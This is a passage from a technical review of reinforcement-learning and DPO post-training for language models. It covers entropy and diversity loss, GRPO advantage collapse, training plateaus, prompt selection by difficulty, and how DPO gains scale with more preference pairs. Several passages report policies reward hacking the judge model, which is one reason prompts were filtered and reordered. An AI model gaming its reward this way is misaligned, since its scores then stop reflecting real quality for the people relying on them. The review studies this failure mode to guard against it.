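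Researchers usually track variety through entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are for each next word or word fragment. When entropy is high, repeated samples tend to differ, but they don't necessarily earn different rewards, since ten differently worded correct answers may all score the same.

The ByteDance runs give mixed evidence on whether a lack of variety limits progress. Entropy fell continuously during training, which fits that idea. But entropy was lower for mathematics, programming and logic than for creative writing and role-play, and programming scores kept rising longest. A revised training procedure lowered entropy further on the reasoning tasks and improved their scores. On creative tasks, it kept entropy higher than the original procedure had.

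Shen and colleagues also sampled five responses to each prompt, found the largest edit distance between any two (roughly, how much rewriting would turn one into the other) and compared the rewards. The judge without true answers gave clearly different rewards only when the responses differed a lot. Judges with true answers, and especially verifiers, could also distinguish between nearly identical responses. So as a policy's responses become more alike, a preference-based reward may stop distinguishing between them earlier than a verifier would. This could explain part of the gap between the peaks at steps 2,100 and 2,800, in which case lost variety and reward errors would be acting together.

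Chen and colleagues measured variety by giving the policy up to 256 attempts at each problem. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its success rate on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. Late training hardly changed the typical answer, but the policy lost some of its rarer ways of reaching a correct one.

The loss of diversity seems to follow from the training objective. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward tends to concentrate a policy on a few outcomes even without reward errors or a strong KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) traces much of the fall in entropy to further training on words that the policy already predicts with high confidence. Entropy rose instead of falling when the update for correct answers left out these words.

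*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, reports that performance can keep improving while entropy holds steady, and that the relation between the two varies greatly from task to task. Falling entropy is thus a poor guide to when gains will stop. The spread of rewards matters more directly, and it can disappear when a prompt becomes too easy.

### Prompts with nothing left to teach

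GRPO gives each response an advantage, which determines whether training makes the response more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If three of four responses to a question are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.75, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.43, gives each correct response an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one an advantage of about −1.73. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong one less likely.

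If all four are correct, the average is 1 and every response has an advantage of $(1-1)/(0+\epsilon) = 0$. The update sums each response's gradient multiplied by its advantage, so it is also zero. The same happens when all four are wrong. In both cases, the compute used on the four responses produces no training signal from the reward, and if the loss includes a KL penalty, the only remaining gradient pulls the policy back towards the SFT model.

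Such groups become common as a policy improves. For groups of eight, the chance of equal rewards is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the question:

| Success rate | Groups of eight that give no update |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that between 28 and 45% of groups gave no update. Across 245 training configurations, the share of such groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This doesn't prove that such groups lower accuracy, because the configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy directly.

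Most of the wasted groups came from prompts that were still too hard for the policy, rather than prompts it had already mastered. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups contained only wrong answers and 15.2% contained only correct ones.

The team's remedy is to add artificial rewards when calculating the average and standard deviation. If four correct responses each have a reward of 1, adding one artificial reward of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.9 and makes the standard deviation 0.2. Each real response then gets an advantage of 0.5, so training makes all four more likely. When all the real responses are wrong, adding small positive artificial rewards makes those responses less likely.

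They compared this with other treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Treatment of groups with equal rewards | MATH-500 score | Relative cost of generating responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (standard GRPO) | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop them | 67.1 | 1.0 |
| Replace them with groups from other prompts | 68.3 | 1.8 |
| Add artificial rewards | 74.1 | 1.0 |

Dropping groups that contribute nothing to the update can still help, probably because their zeros no longer dilute the average.

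Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, focused on prompts that were too easy. They kept about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, then trained on nothing else. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Training on the easy problems | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
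| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| More random sampling | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Three artificial zero rewards per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Extra reward for unusual responses | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Extra reward from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Two deliberately wrong responses per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The most effective treatment was to have the policy itself write incorrect solutions and to put two of them in each group of eight. The incorrect solutions had to be realistic. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also restored the difference in rewards, but it lowered the models' average scores to 27.70 and 33.38, below their starting scores.

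Artificial rewards did much worse here with the larger model than in the experiments of He and colleagues, possibly because the training data in those experiments also included many all-wrong groups. When He and colleagues applied artificial rewards only to all-correct groups, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 58.6 to 60.8. Applying them only to all-wrong groups raised it to 63.2.

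The table also includes two attempts to increase variety. More random sampling helped one model and hurt the other, and rewarding unusual responses hurt both. Scoring with a reward model, by contrast, could still reveal useful differences between correct answers. Standard GRPO also improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 3 points, so that model could still learn from the problems. A model with a 95% success rate will often get eight answers right in a row even though it can still improve.

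The content-moderation study found a similar pattern in a very small dataset. The team had a model judge each example six times and picked out 61 on which its verdicts differed. Training on these gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 examples and 0.79 for the easy ones alone.

It is unclear how far this applies to preference training, because reward models rarely give two responses exactly equal scores. Exhausted prompts may then be harmful rather than merely useless. Suppose four equally good answers get rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the policy learns just as strongly from differences that may be pure reward model error.

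Hou and colleagues also divided rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, even for PPO. Their policies may have spent the later steps learning the reward model's small, arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, which would raise the reward but not the benchmark scores. They did not report the spread of rewards within each prompt, so this is a guess. They suggested that inaccurate reward models were adding noise to policy training, which is compatible with this explanation.

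### Can a better recipe raise the plateau?

A plateau may reflect a particular training setup more than a limit on what the policy could learn. The largest test of this idea is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. They described each run by a curve that levels off:

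$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the score after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the score at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. If $B = 2$, the policy achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. In this model, the score levels off under every recipe, but the ceiling varies by recipe.

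One of the largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic rather than from changes to rewards, variety or prompts. The software that generated responses and the software that trained the policy computed slightly different word probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling for an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 would mean solving every problem. The choice of loss function, larger batches and longer responses also raised the ceiling. To deal with exhausted prompts, dropping groups with equal rewards and retiring problems that the policy had solved at least 90% of the time helped too.

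Some runs with small batches showed a plateau like the one Hou and colleagues saw. Scores kept improving on new problems like those in the training set but stalled on outside benchmarks, and larger batches avoided this. Larger batches also helped on one content moderation task, where going from 128 to 1,024 responses per batch raised the share of violations caught from 0.18 to 0.81. The share levelled off at 0.85 from 2,048 responses onwards.

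With the full recipe, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The run reused the same set of about 52,000 problems, so progress didn't depend on constantly adding fresh prompts. Chen and colleagues' policy, by contrast, stopped improving on new problems after five passes over the smaller MATH training set.

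It is less clear which parts of the recipe matter. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even removing the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model at that point. The components seem to compensate for one another.

A recipe tested with verifiers might also work less well with a reward model, because more efficient optimization could lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The best evidence from preference training comes from Shen and colleagues. Their policies kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when trained on prompts selected for low reward scores, while ordinary training levelled off, so a plateau in preference training can be delayed. The selection removed both easy prompts and prompts prone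 to reward hacking, however, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

### How an experiment could separate the causes

None of these studies varied the reward, the prompts and the diversity of responses separately in preference training. The first step would be to separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of fresh prompts. One run could use 200,000 prompts once and another 50,000 prompts four times, with the same batch size and number of steps. If both levelled off at the same step and score, a shortage of fresh prompts could not be the reason.

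Researchers could test the three explanations by continuing to train several copies of a policy whose scores have just levelled off. One copy would keep the original training setup for comparison. Mathematics problems would suit this test because a preference reward model and a verifier can both score the same answers.

| Change to the other copies | Cause it tests | Evidence for that cause |
|---|---|---|
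| Replace the reward model with a verifier, keeping the prompts | Reward errors | Scores start rising again |
| Replace prompts whose responses all earn similar rewards, keeping the reward model | Exhausted prompts | Scores start rising again |
| Leave confidently predicted words out of the update, as in *UloRL*, keeping the prompts and reward model | Lost variety | Entropy recovers and scores start rising again |

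The changes would partly overlap. More varied responses could make an exhausted prompt useful again, and a verifier would give equal rewards to correct answers that a reward model had ranked. Researchers would therefore need to record the spread of rewards for each prompt and test the changes both separately and together.

That record would also help to diagnose an ordinary run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, distinguishes a stalled run, in which the responses in each group start earning equal rewards early on, from a saturated one, in which rewards still vary but their average has reached a ceiling. More tuning may fix a stalled run but usually wastes compute on a saturated one. If the rewards come from a reward model, the developer would also need human judgements or a gold reward to recognise saturation.

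Each version would need several runs. In three identical runs by Khatri and colleagues, the ceilings varied by about 2 points in either direction. The full gain from RLHF in Hou and colleagues' comparison of PPO with GRPO was only 1.3 to 3.2 points. If preference training is equally variable, researchers who run each version only once could easily identify the wrong cause.

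## Do more training prompts help, and which ones?

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance trained their policy on millions of additional prompts, but it did not improve. Selecting a small subset of the new prompts did help, though other studies have reached different conclusions about whether to keep harder or easier prompts.

### Five million extra prompts

The ByteDance team started with one million prompts from public sources and human annotators. They added five million more, mostly from open-source collections, covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and creative writing. Training on all six million gave an overall test score of 37.7, the same score the 25-billion-parameter policy reached with the original million.

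However, the policy may not have seen six times as many prompts. Its score peaked around step 3,500, and it would have needed about 1,700 prompts per step to get through six million by then. If the batches were smaller than that, the new prompts would have changed the mix of prompts it saw more than the number.

To find out why the new prompts hadn't helped, the team looked at their rewards. The judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 against a reference (a true answer or the best of several SFT responses), and a score above 0.5 meant that it preferred the response to the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but a substantial portion of the high-scoring responses were reward hacking, which was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

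### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Shen and colleagues then designed a selection method called Pre-PPO:

1. The 25-billion-parameter model answers the new prompts, and the judge model scores the answers.
2. The team normalizes the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
3. They keep the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest normalized scores, about 500,000.
4. They add these to the original million and train the policy again.

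The idea is that low-scoring prompts leave the policy more to learn and are less open to reward hacking. Scores must be normalized because typical scores differ between domains. Suppose creative-writing prompts average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and mathematics prompts average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by raw score would pick a mathematics prompt that scores 0.5 before a creative-writing prompt that scores 0.6, even though the mathematics prompt is only half a standard deviation below its domain's average and the creative-writing prompt is two below.

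The full method also changed the order of tasks, so that training began with programming and mathematics. These are the overall scores on two test sets, the second of which was harder:

| Policy | Test set | Original prompts | Full method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25B | First | 37.7 | 38.8 | 1.1 |
| 150B | First | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
| 25B | Second | 23.9 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| 150B | Second | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |

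The second test set is the better check, because the team used the first to choose the best checkpoint from each run. (The two sets share some questions.)

Human evaluators also preferred the new 150-billion-parameter policy, scoring it 67.6 overall, compared with 64.4 for the policy trained on the original prompts, a gain of 3.2 points (p = 0.01). Among the five skills, only science and mathematics had a statistically significant gain, of 3.9 points (p = 0.04). Programming gained 3.8 points, knowledge 2.8, creative writing 2.5 and instruction following 1.6. Evaluators also noticed more frequent problems with how code was displayed.

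The human evaluation tested both changes together, but the automatic tests separated them for the larger policy. These scores are from the harder test set:

| Training | Overall | Science and mathematics | Programming | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.5 | 36.3 |
| With selected prompts | 35.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 | 35.9 |
| With selected prompts and new task order | 35.4 | 31.9 | 50.7 | 36.4 |

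The selected prompts produced most of the overall gain. They raised scores on language-processing tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task about as much as on science and mathematics, but hardly changed instruction following.

Performance fell noticeably when Shen and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. Another possibility is that performance fell because the original million prompts, which partly came from human annotators, made up less of the mix. Their share was 67% with a tenth of the new prompts, 50% with a fifth and 29% with half. The team did not report a run with a random tenth, which would have shown whether low scores mattered or only the smaller number of new prompts.

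### Starting with programming and mathematics

The new task order began with programming prompts alone, gradually added mathematics and ended with the full mixture. Programming came first because unit tests are hard to exploit. Performance on tasks scored by learned preferences had peaked earliest in previous runs, so introducing them later gave the policy time to learn other skills before reward hacking began.

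The 25-billion-parameter policy's programming scores passed the ordinary run's plateau in fewer than 1,000 steps. The policy had trained on more programming prompts by then, which would explain why its scores rose faster but not why they went above the plateau.

Shen and colleagues suggest a further reason: a policy that first learns large differences between responses may then become worse at learning small ones. The preference-based judge mostly detected large differences, whereas two solutions to a programming problem may differ by one line that decides whether the program works. They did not test this explanation by sorting prompts according to how much their responses differed, as measuring those differences at that scale would have taken a lot of resources. For the larger policy, the new order added only 0.3 points overall, so it matters mainly to developers who care about programming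 and mathematics.

### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that a prompt is hard, that it is faulty, or that the judge underrates good responses. For example, if a mathematics problem has a wrong reference answer, every correct solution will get a low score.

Selecting the lowest-scoring prompts concentrates such mistakes. If 2% of the five million new prompts were faulty and all of them scored in the lowest tenth, they would make up 20% of the selected prompts. Training on them would make correct answers less likely.

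The selected prompts improved the policy, so the useful ones must have outweighed any faulty ones. The filter was still imperfect, since results improved slightly when the team restored some of the excluded mathematics and logic prompts.

Selection also relied only on the smaller model's scores. The larger policy still benefited, but a prompt that challenges a small model may be too easy for a large one. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of responses and identify prompts that no longer challenged the policy. That model classified 8.1% of prompts as no longer challenging for a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and 40.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

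Outside researchers can't check how much any of this affected the ByteDance results, because the models, prompts and reward system are private.

### When easier prompts work better

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about difficulty using public models and prompts. They measured the difficulty of each of the 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback by the average reward of ten sampled responses, with a lower average meaning a harder prompt. They then sampled five responses to each prompt, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and trained policies on the pairs with DPO.

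The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

| Training prompts | Tulu 3 8B (SFT model) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Equal number from the rest | 29.5% | 28.6% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts brought smaller gains for Tulu and Mistral but made almost no difference for Llama, which started as the strongest of the three. Choosing the preferred response from 20 samples, or taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model, did no better than ordinary training on the full set, so a lack of good responses does not fully explain the problem.

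Xiao and colleagues also trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts:

| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

Of the several percentages of prompts tried with Tulu, 30% gave the best AlpacaEval score, so luck may account for part of that result. But the easiest prompts also did best on Arena Hard. Volume has some value too, since using all the prompts instead of a random 30% raised scores by 0.9 to 4.7 points.

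Low-scoring prompts may have helped at ByteDance and hurt in Xiao and colleagues' experiments because the scores measured different things. At ByteDance, very high scores were often a sign of reward hacking, so dropping prompts with such scores removed bad rewards. Xiao and colleagues scored responses from policies that had not yet been trained against the reward model, so high scores were more likely to be deserved. They also ranked all prompts together without normalizing by domain, so their hardest quarter may have contained many prompts from domains that the reward model generally scores low.

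The training methods also differ. In a long PPO run, the policy can master easy prompts and stop learning from them. DPO trains on fixed pairs, which still contain a better and a worse response no matter how much the policy improves.

### Dropping prompts that are always or never solved

With verifiable rewards, difficulty has a clearer definition, the share of a model's responses that are wrong. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models by GRPO on different tenths of GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. Every run used the same number of problems, responses and updates. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

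| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems always gave the best results, but training on a random tenth came within five points. Training on the easiest tenth fell up to 31 points behind, so avoiding easy problems mattered more than finding the hardest ones.

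The likely reason is that GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. With Qwen3-4B, 34% of updates on the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 4% on the easiest. Llama, which started out weaker, had mixed results in 21% of updates on its easiest problems and gained almost as much from training on those as on harder ones.

These models can solve even the hardest problems in GSM8K. For more difficult collections, developers usually drop both the easiest and the hardest problems. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes keeping problems with a success rate above zero and up to 80%. *VeriGraph* (2026), on training data-analysis agents, uses a range of 10 to 80%, which means one to six successes among the eight responses sampled per prompt. For open-ended tasks, a response counts as a success if a judge model's score passes a threshold.

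The lower cut-off should depend on how many responses the developer can generate per problem. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 responses contains a success about 8% of the time, and a group of 512 contains one 99% of the time. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) started with a problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed 4,096 times out of 4,096. Fine-tuning on 50 correct solutions raised the model's success rate to 1.3%, and reinforcement learning with 512 responses per step then raised it to 80% within 50 steps. This took a lot of compute for one problem, so dropping such problems may still be sensible.

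Preference rewards rarely divide responses into right and wrong, but similar rules can still filter prompts. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a later ByteDance model, describes dropping prompts without checkable answers if their responses all got similar rewards. The team also dropped those on which an earlier reinforcement-learning run had raised the reward by more than a set amount. The first rule can remove hopeless prompts as well as easy ones, unlike Pre-PPO's low-score rule.

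Any prompt filter becomes outdated as the policy improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a method that selects prompts by their past results, then checks them against the current policy. Most prompts that failed the check had become too easy. The developers of ZAYA1-8B therefore filtered their prompts again between stages of training. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), they could usually trace a plateau to prompts that were too easy or effectively impossible, or to faults in the data or checker that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

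Checking the difficulty of prompts during training takes extra compute, because the policy has to generate responses that the developer then throws away. A small model that predicts difficulty can avoid much of this work. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), this method achieved similar results to generating and discarding responses, with up to 69% fewer responses. Compared with random selection, it raised final scores by 1.6 to 1.9 points in mathematics and 4.1 to 5.7 in logic.

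Selecting prompts by difficulty sometimes only speeds up learning. In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused prompts that the policy solved about half the time. Accuracy rose faster at first, but ordinary training later caught up, which they attribute to settings that reused prompts too aggressively.

### Making easy prompts harder

Developers can also change prompts that have become too easy. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) was one of the first studies to do this for RLHF. Its method, eva, rewrites prompts as the policy improves. For verifiable tasks, *Composition-RL* (2026) combines problems that the policy always solves into harder ones.

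Kim and colleagues add requirements to prompts instead. One prompt asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note for long absences, and every response scored 100. When they added a requirement to name the specific policy, the average score on the original criteria fell to 92.5. The scores also varied, so the model had something to learn from.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 4,000 real user prompts, with a judge model scoring each response against a list of criteria. The scores are averages over three instruction-following benchmarks:

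| Training prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 |
| Unchanged | 50.5 |
| Rewritten in advance to be harder | 50.2 |
| Rewritten with eva's method | 51.0 |
| Requirement added when two current responses were equally good | 52.0 |

Making prompts harder without considering the current policy did not help. In another comparison, adding requirements to every prompt did worse than adding them to a random 28%. Choosing the prompts with the smallest spread of rewards did slightly worse than choosing at random, and choosing them by directly comparing two responses worked best. Most of these differences were under a point, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the advantage over unchanged prompts.

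### Fewer prompts, used more often

Most experiments that isolate the number of distinct prompts use math problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares runs that processed the same total number of problems but repeated smaller sets more often. Training on a set 25 times worked about as well as training once on 25 times as many different problems. At 100 repetitions, the policy overfitted.

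*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar result for distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's solutions. The training sets ranged from 500 problems with 128 solutions each to about 16,000 problems with 4 each. Accuracy hardly changed between these sets across four base models and five mathematics benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because imitation doesn't depend on mixed results within a group.

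Preference training can also produce large gains with few prompts. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained policies against a preference reward model with only 7,500 prompts from real users. In one ordinary RLHF run, an 8-billion-parameter policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.8 to 46.7. They report that prompts from real users worked better than synthetic ones, but the real prompts were both harder and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show which quality mattered.

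The variety of tasks in the training prompts matters separately from the number of problems of each kind. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, training on mathematics improved results on new mathematics problems but barely helped with programming or science questions, and larger models even got worse at logic puzzles. Adding programming and logic problems might have fixed this, but adding more mathematics problems would not have.

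### Choosing prompts for a particular run

The invented project makes three passes over 5,000 training prompts in 60 steps, so 5,000 more prompts of the same kind would probably add little. If the mathematics results carry over to preference training, the project could repeat its prompts about 25 times, which is enough for 500 steps. Reward hacking would probably end the useful part of the run long before that.

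New prompts would be more valuable if they covered requests that users often make but the current set leaves out. A project that trains only on essay requests, for example, should add programming questions before more essay topics.

Prompt difficulty matters more the longer an online run continues, because the policy keeps mastering prompts. The developers could periodically compare two responses from the current policy to each prompt, and replace or modify prompts where neither is better. For DPO with a weak starting model, Xiao and colleagues' results favour easier prompts instead. In either case, the developers should read some responses at both ends of the reward scale before filtering, since the highest scores may come from reward hacking and the lowest from faulty prompts.

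## How much does direct preference optimization gain from more pairs?

More pairs improve a DPO policy when they add new prompts, but six times as many pairs on the same prompts add almost nothing. Selection can matter more than volume, as when a curated set of 190,000 pairs outperformed the 271,000-pair set that most of it came from. The measured gain also depends heavily on the learning rate, and an unsuitable rate can make extra data appear to hurt the policy.

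The answer can differ from RLHF because DPO uses comparisons differently. In the invented project, a reward model trained on 12,000 comparisons went on to score 120,000 new responses. With DPO, the policy would learn only from the 8,000 responses that make up those comparisons, and it would get no feedback on anything it wrote later. (Online versions of DPO do collect fresh labels during training, usually from a judge model, so the judge's size matters too.)

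Many stored pairs also come from other models. If the policy would almost never write either response, changing their relative probability has little direct effect on its output. Any improvement then depends on the training generalizing to responses the policy does write. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, compared preference sets built from the same prompts, with and without responses from the SFT model to be trained. Including that model's own responses gave a better policy than using only other models' responses.

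### Growing the dataset

In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, an early experiment on data volume, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of three public datasets, separately and pooled, with three random seeds for each amount. They compared each trained policy with the starting model on MT-Bench, a set of questions with an AI judge. The improvements below are the trained policy's win percentage minus the starting model's.

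| Training data | Pairs in the full set | Best improvement | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (conversations) | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| OpenOrca (questions and answers) | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback (questions and answers) | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three pooled | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

Training on larger portions of the pool generally produced better policies, but the average dipped at 60% and one of the three runs diverged from the other two. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so some of this variation is probably noise.

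Mixing sources seems to have mattered more than adding pairs from any one of them. UltraFeedback had over eight times as many pairs as Capybara, yet its best result was less than a point higher. Policies trained on portions of the pooled data, the smallest of which had about 13,000 pairs, improved by 15.4 points on average, nearly twice the best result from UltraFeedback alone.

The Tülu 3 team separated the effect of new prompts from that of new pairs more directly. When every pair had its own prompt, larger datasets produced noticeably better policies on several benchmarks. The team then expanded UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, without adding prompts. Pairing the responses in different ways gave sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest set did about as well on average as the smallest, and scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading test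 called DROP fell slightly as the number of pairs grew.

The four responses to each prompt can form only six pairs, so the 383,000-pair set contained nearly every possible pair. It used each response in up to three pairs and added no new responses. The experiment therefore shows that re-pairing existing responses doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether sampling new responses to the same prompts would.

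New prompts worked slightly better than prompts the model had already seen in SFT, but a mixture of both worked best. The choice of judge hardly mattered. When five language models each labelled the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting policies averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.

More data was not always better even with new prompts. The team had 354,192 pairs available and chose the mixtures with the best average results in development, which had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The main difference is that only the larger model's mixture includes a block of about 83,000 pairs with prompts from real users. Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference set for the later OLMo 3 models, is no larger than these mixtures.

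### A smaller set that worked better

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open DPO datasets under identical training settings. TuluDPO, the dataset for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, gave the best average results. They then built a smaller mixture, UltraMix, from all five.

A language model rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and a reward model scored both responses in each pair. In the four general-purpose datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels. The team kept a pair if its prompt was good and not very easy, and if the reward model agreed with its label. They also removed duplicates and pairs whose preferred response had a low reward, which left 170,000 pairs.

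This version did poorly on programming and instruction following, so the team added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs. Finally, they added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with highly rewarded answers but only average prompts. The table shows average scores over 14 benchmarks for four of the eight models they tested:

| Model | SFT model | TuluDPO (271,000 pairs) | 170,000 pairs | 187,000 pairs | 190,000 pairs (UltraMix) |
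|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. For Llama, its gain over the SFT model was about 50% larger than TuluDPO's. The last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, raised every model's average by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Some of those increases could be chance, since five Tülu 3 SFT models of the same size, trained with different random seeds, differed by up to 0.3 points on a different set of benchmarks.

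UltraMix has fewer pairs but may not contain less preference information, because the reward model used to filter them was trained on a large collection of comparisons. UltraMix also draws on more sources than TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues added pairs to fix weaknesses on the same benchmarks they report, so the advantage may be smaller on other tests. It still held on six models that were not used to design the mixture.

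The type of pair mattered as well as its quality. Training Llama on a dataset of programming pairs alone raised its score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science test from 55.0 to 45.1. The apparent gain from adding such pairs would therefore depend on the benchmark.

### Why a wider range of values needs more data

Combining datasets also gives a policy more distinct things to learn. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses how well DPO generalizes as the number of values and the amount of data change. The details below are from its first version, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024).

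Their example is a collection of statements that express or contradict a personality trait, such as being averse to risk. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement, and the preferred answer is yes or no. Im and Li make several simplifying assumptions:

- There are $K$ values, each with one cluster of prompts that express it and another of prompts that contradict it. Every cluster has $Q$ training prompts, so there are $N = 2KQ$ pairs.
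- Inside the model, each prompt is a list of $d$ numbers, $g(x)$. These lists have a part that all prompts share and a part that depends on the value, and the directions for different values are at right angles.
- All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected responses, and every response is a single token (a word or word fragment).
- Clusters are narrow, and training stops early, while the loss is still fairly close to its starting value.

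Let $r_j$ be the reward margin of pair $j$, the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. When only the model's last layer changes, the margin grows according to

$$\tau\,\frac{dr_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,S_{ij}\,\big[g(x_i)^{\top}g(x_j)\big]$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $S_{ij}$ records whether two pairs share responses. It is 2 if pairs $i$ and $j$ have the same preferred and rejected responses, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if all four responses differ. The factor in brackets measures how similar the two prompts look to the model. Training on one pair therefore helps another only if they share responses and have similar prompts. The same equation holds for a new prompt, so extra pairs do little for requests unlike any in the dataset.

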